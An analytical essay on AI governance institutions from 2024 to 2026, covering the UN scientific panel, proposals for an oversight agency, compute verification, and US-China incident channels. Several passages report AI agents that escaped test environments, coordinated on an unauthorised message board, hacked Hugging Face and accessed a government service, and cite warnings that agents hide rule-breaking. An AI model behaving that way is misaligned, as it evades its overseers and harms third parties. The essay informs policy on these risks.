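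CAISI took part in an official decision about whether a model could be on the market, which its founders in 2023 had given it no power to make. It supplied evidence, but the decision's legal force came from export controls, which another Commerce Department bureau administers, and the warning came from a private company. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The June order had ruled out compulsory approval only under its own section on frontier models, and left other laws untouched.

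Export controls are a poor substitute for a safety law. They restrict access by foreigners, so they would not have kept an American criminal from using Fable 5 if Anthropic had not switched it off for all customers. They also gave Anthropic no published test to pass. The EU's AI Act deals with similar issues through duties that developers can read in advance.

The episode also gave American developers more reason to comply with voluntary requests. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would at first offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the government had approved, as the administration had requested. OpenAI could presumably have refused, but it had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its best models. A testing body with no powers can get more cooperation if developers believe another agency will act against them.

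Outsiders can't yet judge how the review works. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the voluntary accord of 29 September calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to check each company's controls. This could create much more work for the intended readers of the Network's guide, but the accord adds no legal requirement to hire them.

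## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, 2024 to 2026

Most governments have no institute that can test an AI model, and few have staff who can judge other countries' published results. Several scholars had proposed an international panel of experts to read the research and explain it to everyone. Ho and colleagues called theirs the Commission on Frontier AI, and the UN advisory body made a scientific panel the first of its seven recommendations. Governments adopted this idea more fully than any other in the papers of 2018 to 2023. But they left out line-by-line government approval of the panel's summaries, the step that gives the IPCC, the climate panel, much of its political weight.

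### How the climate panel works

Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and its members are 195 governments. A report goes through four stages:

1. Governments commission the report and agree on its outline.
2. Scientists, whom the IPCC does not pay, write the chapters from published research.
3. Other experts and governments comment on the drafts.
4. Government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and every line needs consensus.

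The authors attend the last meeting and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. Delegates accept the chapters themselves without rewriting them.

A government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary cannot easily dismiss it later, but any government can also hold up approval of a sentence it dislikes. In Berlin in 2014, delegates cut a summary's charts of emissions by country income group, although the information stayed in the longer report.

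The procedure is slow. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years. AI changes much faster. The UN Panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, it would double 10 to 18 times in six years.

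In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), Morse, Lall and Trager, who had earlier led the proposal to certify countries, wanted to give governments a say in the panel's annual report without giving each one a veto. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states to review the report. The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 states, voted to change it. A state that lost the vote could add a dissenting footnote. But the council would also need a two-thirds vote to approve the whole report, so 14 states could together block its publication.

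Fifteen to 20 experts with no current ties to government or industry would write the report. Four working groups would update them every six months, and one group would suggest thresholds for judging capabilities and risks. Governments had promised such thresholds at Seoul but had not delivered them. Because companies know the most about their own models, Morse and colleagues would let each working group include up to three people with industry ties.

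### A report without government approval

By then an expert report on AI existed. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, governments commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim edition came out before the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026. The team also published two short updates in late 2025 because a yearly report was too infrequent to keep up with some of the findings.

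Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The panel could advise, but the more than 100 experts who contributed to the report had full discretion over its content. The British AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* plausibly influenced this report, since Bengio co-wrote the paper and it appeared less than four months before the summit. But the IPCC was an obvious model for anyone planning such a report, as the 2018 Canadian and French plan had shown.

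The Safety Report showed that experts could produce a yearly assessment of AI without a long approval process. But it covers only the risks and safety of general-purpose AI, so it offers little help to a ministry deciding whether to use AI in schools or on farms. More than 160 UN members also have no nominee of their own.

### From the Compact to the resolution

On 22 September 2024, UN members agreed to create a global scientific panel on AI as part of the *Global Digital Compact*, a political agreement on technology. The first draft, from April, had given the panel more to do. Under that draft, the panel would report every six months, give early warnings, and help develop common methods for assessing AI. The draft also proposed a yearly dialogue on AI governance that would include staff of AI safety institutes, and an AI fund that would open in 2025 with a target of $100 million.

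The final wording, in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, provides for "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments" and a dialogue involving governments and others. It mentions neither six-monthly reports nor early warnings. Governments asked the Secretary-General to explore ways to finance AI projects but did not set up the fund.

The Compact left the details to a separate resolution. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which began in January 2025. Their first outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), brought back early warnings and added "horizon scanning" for future developments. It also gave the panel a selection committee and its own secretariat. Governments then went through five drafts before the Assembly adopted the resolution:

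| Text (2025) | Who chooses the experts | How governments follow the work | What the Dialogue leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 | The Assembly elects 40 advisers, who contribute to reports | A summary by the co-chairs |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20 appoints 40; states choose half of the committee | A new "Plenary on AI" meets twice a year | A declaration that the Assembly adopts |
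| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General lists 40 and the Assembly appoints them | One discussion a year in the Assembly | A chapter in the Compact's 2027 review |
| Third revision, 24 June | The same, with at most two experts per nationality | Up to two discussions a year | An Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same, with at most two per employer or other affiliation | Up to two discussions a year | A negotiated declaration |
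| Adopted text, 26 August | The same, with both limits | Up to two discussions a year | Consultations on "common understandings" |

CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a zero draft that split the panel into experts and elected advisers. Civil society groups warned in ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025) that the advisers could politicise the panel's work. The drafters responded in May by proposing an independent appointment committee, as described in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. Three weeks later, they removed the committee and the Plenary in the June draft, which Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights organisation, called "a clear regression".

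Later drafts restored some of what had been dropped. The 4 June draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but by 24 June disclosure was compulsory.

Governments argued longest over what the Dialogue should produce. One proposed outcome, a resolution on AI governance, was contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The July draft replaced it with "negotiations to elaborate a declaration", and the adopted text provides only for consultations. The change matters because consultations can end in a list of topics, whereas negotiators bargain over a text that their governments will have to defend.

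### What the Panel may do

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Members can be company employees but not UN employees. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Each year they publish a summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can add thematic briefs when they see a need.

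The summary must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel could report, for example, that independent audits had found dangerous behaviour in several models, but it could not recommend that governments require audits. The IPCC has long described its own work in almost the same words, so this limit came from the IPCC model rather than from governments' demands over AI. Morse and colleagues also wanted objective reports with no political judgments. The advisory body that recommended creating the Panel was under no such limit and told governments which institutions to build.

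The Panel also has to work from existing research, although Ho and colleagues had thought their Commission might need to encourage more. The elements paper would have let the Panel initiate research on gaps in countries' ability to use AI, but the resolution does not. The resolution also gives the Panel no right to information from companies, so the Panel cannot make a developer disclose a worrying test result.

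The adopted text excludes military AI from the activities of both the Panel and the Dialogue. The Compact had already dealt only with the non-military domain, and drafts of the text stated the exclusion explicitly from the third revision onwards. The certification scheme of Trager and colleagues was also limited to non-military AI. The UN handles military uses in separate talks, including long-running ones on autonomous weapons. The exclusion will be hard to apply to a general-purpose model that both a hospital and an army use.

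The resolution provides no new budget. UN staff support the Panel "within existing resources and mandates", and governments, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions, which must be public. Oweke attributes part of this arrangement to competition among UN agencies for money and for control of AI work, which made governments unwilling to hand the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office. They spread the job over several agencies instead.

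### Independence from whom?

The countries that Oweke represented wanted governments to give the Panel administrative guidance and take a greater part in nominating its experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The IPCC and the biodiversity panel, IPBES, each have a plenary of member states that sets their rules. The AI negotiators could not agree on detailed principles and, by Oweke's account for the Council on Foreign Relations, settled for a vague text, so the 40 experts had to work out their own procedures after they took office.

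Almost everyone wanted the panel to be independent of large technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for American technology companies. Morse and colleagues would have allowed such people only in working groups, not on the committee that writes the annual report. The limit of two members per affiliation prevents one company from dominating but still allows the industry to be well represented. There is a case for including these members, since much of the relevant knowledge never leaves the companies.

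The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The EU welcomed the consensus, while the developing countries said their flexibility should not be mistaken for giving up on their priorities, according to the United Nations' meeting record, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Secretary-General presented his list of members. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that he chose from more than 2,600 candidates. The United States demanded a recorded vote and lost it 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly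 Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing the nominee's links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

Britain asked the new members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted them to treat help for developing countries as a core issue. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list of members. Two of those members are American, so the vote did not cut the Panel off from American researchers. But the United States government, which hosts most frontier developers, has no commitment to the Panel's findings.

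### The first reports

The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Bengio now leads both the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report. This should keep the two from accidentally contradicting each other, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the members' terms began. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven subjects, which range from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety, a much wider field than the Safety Report covers. The Panel said that governments need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may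 be too late to act. It also warned that safeguards were not keeping up with what AI can do. Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the report's definition of AI. Earlier OECD and EU definitions had already partly separated AI systems from the people who build them, and in Salvaggio's view the Panel's version goes further. If lawmakers copy it, they may write rules for systems and overlook the companies that make choices about them. Salvaggio also points to a passage that contradicts this tendency by tracing harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". One definition probably won't determine how a parliament assigns responsibility, but the criticism shows that experts who are not allowed to recommend policies can still influence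 them through the terms they use. The Compact's first draft had asked the Panel to help with common definitions.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered at the UN in New York. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's announcement of the brief, identifies three conditions that had come together outside a laboratory: a goal that the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

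The Panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty about one as a sign that AI would stay controllable. It suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, a term the UN normally uses for war and peace.

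This brief comes close to the early warning that governments had removed from the Panel's mandate. A body on the IPCC's timetable could not have published it within months of the incident, and line-by-line approval would have let a single government block the comparison with collective security. But Oweke notes that these faster thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, and the Panel released this one in an unedited version.

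### The Geneva Dialogue

The Global Dialogue, which the UN had formally launched in September 2025, held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists four initiatives that Guterres announced there: a pledge on child safety, a network for building countries' AI skills, a Global Fund for AI, and a scheme for transparency about AI's environmental effects. The network and the fund revive two of the advisory body's 2024 recommendations. The announcement did not itself finance the fund, and the Compact's first draft had expected one to be running by 2025.

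In their September summary, the co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Governments therefore disagreed about what to regulate, what to do first, and whether they needed any new institution. Two days of meetings were unlikely to settle these disagreements, because the resolution gives the Dialogue no power to decide anything and the first co-chairs had to choose even the discussion topics carefully to keep every country taking part.

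### Why this proposal survived the drafting

| What scholars and early drafts included | What the UN has | Outcome | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts assess research on AI for all governments | A yearly report and thematic briefs | Kept | Documented for the advisory body; plausible for Ho and colleagues |
| States review and approve the report | Discussions in the Assembly, with no approval | Dropped | Nothing to grade |
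| Report authors have no current industry ties | Disclosure of interests and two members per affiliation | Narrowed | Plausible |
| Early warnings | None in the resolution; a brief on a real incident in 2026 | Revived | Resemblance only |
| The panel encourages new research | Existing research only | Dropped | Nothing to grade |
| Common thresholds or testing methods | None | Dropped | Nothing to grade |

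The link between proposal and institution is better established here than for most of the other proposals. The United Nations Information Center in Washington calls the Panel "the direct product" of the advisory body's recommendation. But the Compact's first draft already included a panel in April 2024, five months before the advisory body's final report. The influence could have begun with the body's interim report of December 2023, which listed scientific assessment first among its functions. Hickok and colleagues claim some credit for their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had sent the advisory body a plan for a panel. Several people had the idea, and no official text names an academic paper as its source.

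The Panel was also cheap and required very little of governments, which did not have to admit inspectors, change a law or pay a fixed contribution. Developing countries, many of which belonged to no other AI initiative, gained a source of advice and seats for their experts. The IPCC and the Safety Report had both shown that such a body could work.

Most important, a panel can operate without the consent of the strongest AI power. An inspectorate would need access to American laboratories, and a certification scheme would mean little if the United States ignored it. The Panel needs only published research and experts willing to read it, so it could continue after the United States voted against it. But the same independence limits its usefulness, because nobody has to supply it with evidence or respond to its findings, and it has no power to act on its warnings.

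Leaving out government approval was probably the right choice because AI changes so fast. But approval is how the IPCC's member governments commit themselves to the science, and the UN panel has no such step. The two-thirds vote that Morse and colleagues proposed, which nobody has tried, might have preserved some of that commitment.

### The decisions due in 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair it. The Panel must present its annual report at the Dialogue, so its first comprehensive report should be ready by then.

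The new co-chairs must also hold the consultations on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into a high-level review of the Compact in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation thinks the co-chairs could use the Panel's work to guide the consultations. That might help governments agree on which risks deserve attention, but scientific findings will not resolve their dispute over institutions, which is mostly about power and money.

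At the review, the Assembly can also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form. Guterres, who championed both bodies, will have left office by then. The current Panel members' terms run until February 2029, about 17 months after the review. The resolution does not specify what happens if governments fail to agree on any common understandings.

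## Renewed calls for an oversight agency in 2026

The UN Panel can warn governments about AI, but it cannot inspect a laboratory or order a developer to stop. In September 2026, two years after the UN advisory body declined to recommend an agency, the leaders of about 20 countries asked UN members to explore an institution with more power. In those two years, researchers kept publishing designs for such an institution, and engineers began to work out what its inspectors could check.

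### Two designs from 2025

Haydn Belfield, who co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed four institutions in a July 2025 paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI*. National regulators would use compute thresholds to decide which developers must assess risks and get approval. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national regimes. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries without a certified regime from importing advanced AI chips. A public-private partnership run by the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs.

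The first three institutions work much like the IAIO, but the only penalty is being denied chips. Belfield's version needs only the cooperation of the few countries in the chip supply chain, so customs officers don't have to find out whether a pump or a car was designed with uncertified AI. This is easier to organise, but it gives those countries most of the power.

The penalty also weakens as other countries learn to make their own chips. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese firms had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they are allowed to buy, because China was building its own supply. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, a chip agreement would have some force for a while, but less each year. The fourth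 institution might also undermine the second, since China has little reason to trust an agency whose leading members are jointly building the most powerful AI.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (March 2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed proposals made since 2023 and added their own, which they called a conditional treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, their information security and how they run the company. The international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Developers could continue if they were below the threshold or had passed an audit.

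This plan uses institutes that already exist, which saves years. But most of them cannot require developers to give them access to a model, so their governments would first have to pass laws granting that power. The American institute would matter most because most frontier developers are in the United States, but it has orders to resist burdensome foreign regulation.

### What inspectors could check

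Both designs assume that someone can tell whether a country or company is keeping its commitments. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board has published a brief on verifying frontier AI. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examined how far hardware could help with verification.

Counting chips is the easiest part. A large data centre is a building full of expensive equipment from a handful of manufacturers, and it uses too much electricity to escape notice. An invented example shows what a count can establish. A treaty requires an audit for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer declares a site with 50,000 H100 chips and says that over 60 days it used them partly for a training run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and partly to serve customers. At the speed that Clark assumed in 2024, the whole site could have performed:

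50,000 chips × 1,440 hours × 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The inspectors now know that the run cannot have exceeded about twice the threshold, unless the chips were running more efficiently than assumed. To establish whether it stayed below the threshold, they need to find out what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

Where there are no cloud billing records to check, inspectors could use software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic. It was right 95% of the time in cooperative tests, but even at that accuracy, most of its alarms could be false. If inspectors examined 1,000 large computing jobs, of which 10 were secret training runs, and the software was right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would catch nine or ten of the secret runs and also flag about 50 innocent jobs. Inspectors could follow up 60 alarms if the host let them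 in, but a developer that disguised its work might not set one off.

Inspectors could settle more of these questions with chips that record their own operations. By the estimates in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a programme started in December 2026 would give them a dependable tool between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Inspectors can also test the model itself, as government institutes already do, within the limits that the Network's guide describes. But no method can show that a developer has not kept or leaked a copy.

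A treaty signed now would allow reasonably good verification of large declared sites, but verifying what happens inside them would require a lot of help from the developer. That would be enough for governments that mostly trust each other and want reassurance, but not for two rivals who each expect the other to cheat.

### Agents outside their test environments

Until 2026, advocates of an agency mostly argued about dangers that nobody had seen. That summer, they could point to real incidents. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July after breaking out of their test environments and coordinating on an unauthorised message board. The hack was the subject of the UN Panel's first brief.

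In another case, in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia's prime minister disclosed the breach in New York on 23 September.

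Neither incident did damage on the scale that the agency proposals were meant to prevent, but both count against the view that each country can manage its own AI. Australia was setting up an AI safety institute and had no frontier developer of its own. The model that entered its system was being tested abroad by a company Australia did not regulate. Ho and colleagues had described this kind of harm in 2023, though they imagined a criminal using the model.

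The incidents are also relevant to the three triggers that the UN advisory body named in 2024 for reconsidering an agency. The first was the prospect of AI that no one can control or contain. An official could argue either way about whether this was met, since the OpenAI agents escaped their containment but only for a limited time. The second trigger, untraceable systems, was not met, because people could trace the agents back to OpenAI.

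### The call for control

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, including the president of the European Commission. A version published by the Dutch government the next day lists 21 countries. The signatory countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

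The one-page official text of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) makes three requests. The first is that companies adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks. The second is that governments and regional organisations coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The third is that UN members build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" able to set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

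News reports made this sound firmer. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a body that would "verify compliance" and meet when AI crossed agreed thresholds. The call itself does not mention agreeing on thresholds, and an institution can enable verification by publishing methods and leaving the checking to others. The placement of the word "mandatory" is also odd, because companies cannot make anything mandatory for their competitors, and the leaders did not ask governments to pass a testing law, though many of them could have introduced one at home.

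The table below compares the call with the 2023 proposals. The labels describe only the text, since no government has yet adopted any of it.

| Function in the 2023 proposals | What the leaders asked for in September 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An international body sets safety standards | UN members explore an institution able to set them | Revived |
| Inspectors check developers, or auditors check countries | The institution could "enable verification"; the text names no inspectors | Revived, with less force |
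| Independent experts assess models | Testing before release by evaluators with enough access | Kept |
| Crossing a threshold brings a system under inspection | Crossing a threshold brings states to a meeting | Narrowed |
| Members get access to AI or computing power | Access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation | Narrowed |
| An authority limits how widely developers deploy a system | Nothing | Dropped |
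| Countries that fall short lose trade or chips | Nothing | Dropped |
| An agency tracks chips or computing power | Nothing | Dropped |

The leaders left out every measure that would make refusal cost a country or company money. They also left out chip tracking, the part of verification that works best today. That omission may have been deliberate, because several signatories buy many chips and would be among the first to have them counted.

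The call cites no academic paper. Academic work could plausibly have influenced it, because researchers had proposed each of the surviving functions, but the leaders could have taken nearly all of them from other governments. Governments at the Seoul summit had promised shared risk thresholds in 2024, and the UN advisory body had listed standards and verification among the tasks of a possible agency.

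### The six absentees

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, as Stanciuc notes. The first two matter most, because their developers make the great majority of notable models. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council is on the Finnish list either. A body founded by the signatories alone would have almost no frontier laboratories in its member states.

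Some governments would still use such an agency. The European Commission's president signed, and since August the Commission has been able to demand access to a model sold in the EU and restrict its sale. Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya have institutes in the Network. Together these governments could test every model sold to them and recognise each other's results. But they would be testing at the point of sale, after training and any use inside the company. Both of the summer's incidents happened during testing, before a customer was involved.

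France, which did not join the call, used its September presidency of the Security Council to convene a ministerial briefing on frontier AI on 23 September. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, this was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes it easier to get cyber, biological and chemical knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

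The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That objection applies to inspections and also to the kind of forum Erdélyi and Goldsmith recommended in 2018, which would start with research summaries and gradually acquire powers. It would give American officials a reason to stay away from the first meeting. President Trump repeated the point in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

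China took the opposite position at the Council. Five days later, its foreign ministry said it wanted the UN to have a central role and called for a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Xi Jinping had asked for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. The day before his speech, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish WAICO, which China proposed and will host.

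The ministry's statement does not amount to support for an inspectorate. It does not mention inspections, and a government can praise UN governance without risking anything when the United States is certain to block it. WAICO is further along than anything the September call asks for, but China designed it for cooperation. It also gives Beijing a forum of its own if talks elsewhere go badly. Using it that way would be the forum shopping that Cihon and colleagues described.

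### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China both stayed away from the call. On 20 September, Bessent proposed a narrower arrangement to Chinese officials in Manhattan, under which the two governments would alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Leaving them out made agreement easier, but it also meant the arrangement gave China no benefit that it would lose by ignoring an alert.

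Xi was in Washington for a summit that week. The talks ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The next day, both governments published statements saying they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

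The White House calls the channel the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's foreign ministry calls it the China–US AI Dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The wording could affect which incidents are reported. Bessent described the channel as a way to report serious incidents involving a country's "SI models", and if that means only the most advanced systems, a failure in an older model that runs a power grid might not count.

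More importantly, EconoTimes found that no public document states who will staff the channel, which incidents a government must report, or what either side should do after an alert. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche compared the channel with the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. LaRoche argued that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

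Suppose the agents in the OpenAI incidents had broken into a server in Shanghai instead of one belonging to Hugging Face. Chinese officials would have seen software from an American company entering a Chinese network through security holes, which is also what an American intelligence operation looks like. A quick message from Washington would have helped only if Beijing believed it, and Beijing would have been more likely to believe it if the two governments had already exchanged such messages about smaller matters. Exchanging messages about smaller matters requires a low threshold for reporting. But each report also reveals a weakness in a government's own systems to a rival, which is a reason to prefer a high threshold.

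Another limit of the channel is that it connects only the two governments, so it would not have helped Australia. The 21-country call is for reporting shared among all countries, but the country whose companies had the incidents is not one of the 21.

It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked for the date of the first meeting, referred the question to "the competent department", according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (speech in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later the governments had still not announced a separate date. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November names no safety mechanism,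 and Bessent's description of its results, as reported by AsiaOne, does not mention a session of the dialogue.

Bessent reported one agreement from Shenzhen, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is wider than the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It also runs counter to what Trager and colleagues expected, which was that military AI would take longer to agree on than civilian AI. The leaders could agree quickly partly because neither side has to prove that it is complying. Checking whether a person was involved in a strike would require looking inside the other side's command systems.

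The United States and China continued to compete during these talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent remotely. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

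### Paris and the G20

France, Britain and Japan, three of the six absentees, accepted much of the call in November, but the text they signed does not include the agency. Nine governments and nine companies signed the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. The other six governments were Sierra Leone and five that had signed the call in September: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google or Meta.

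The Paris text names the September call and is more detailed. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards. They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in one format and set up a public repository, which might include test methods and benchmarks. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model within their control, even during training or internal use. Policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

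Some of these commitments are stronger than those in the call. The signatories commit to ensuring "strict compliance" with safety standards, with national authorities overseeing developers and independent evaluators taking part. The IAIO design also has national regulators oversee firms, but it adds an international body to check the regulators, which these commitments lack. Developers promise to support outside evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that now refuses access has not clearly promised to change.

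The September leaders had wanted to explore creating an institution. In Paris the signatories agreed to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for reporting incidents would help, and what its scope could be. They assigned the comparison of test methods to existing networks, naming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders had asked for an authority with inspectors, and their company has now signed a text that doesn't include one. This suggests that governments were offering much less than OpenAI's leaders had wanted. It doesn't prove that the leaders changed their minds, since companies sign the texts that governments present to them.

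Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement in another forum, the G20, during his country's coming presidency. The group's members include the United States, China, India and Japan. On 12 November Britain also signed a statement with Norway, one of the two countries that launched the call. The *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) covers international governance, computing power, defence and AI security.

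The G20 would include the missing countries, but it has no secretariat and usually works by consensus, so the United States could remove anything resembling global governance from the G20's conclusions. An agreement on incident reporting looks more achievable because the United States and China have already accepted the principle.

### How far a call is from a negotiation

None of these texts starts negotiations on an agency. That would require a negotiating mandate, which is a decision by states that opens formal talks, sets out the subject and who may take part, and often sets a deadline. Diplomats then get instructions from their governments and bargain over a draft. A leader who signs an appeal to "explore" something has not instructed anyone to negotiate, and could meet the request by holding a seminar.

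The difference can be years. The UN General Assembly voted in December 2019 to set up a committee to draft a convention on cybercrime, and adopted the text in December 2024. Even the UN Panel, which has no powers, took about eight months to negotiate after all UN members had agreed that it should exist. UN members have made no such agreement about an agency, and the next scheduled UN step, the consultations on "common understandings", is not a negotiation.

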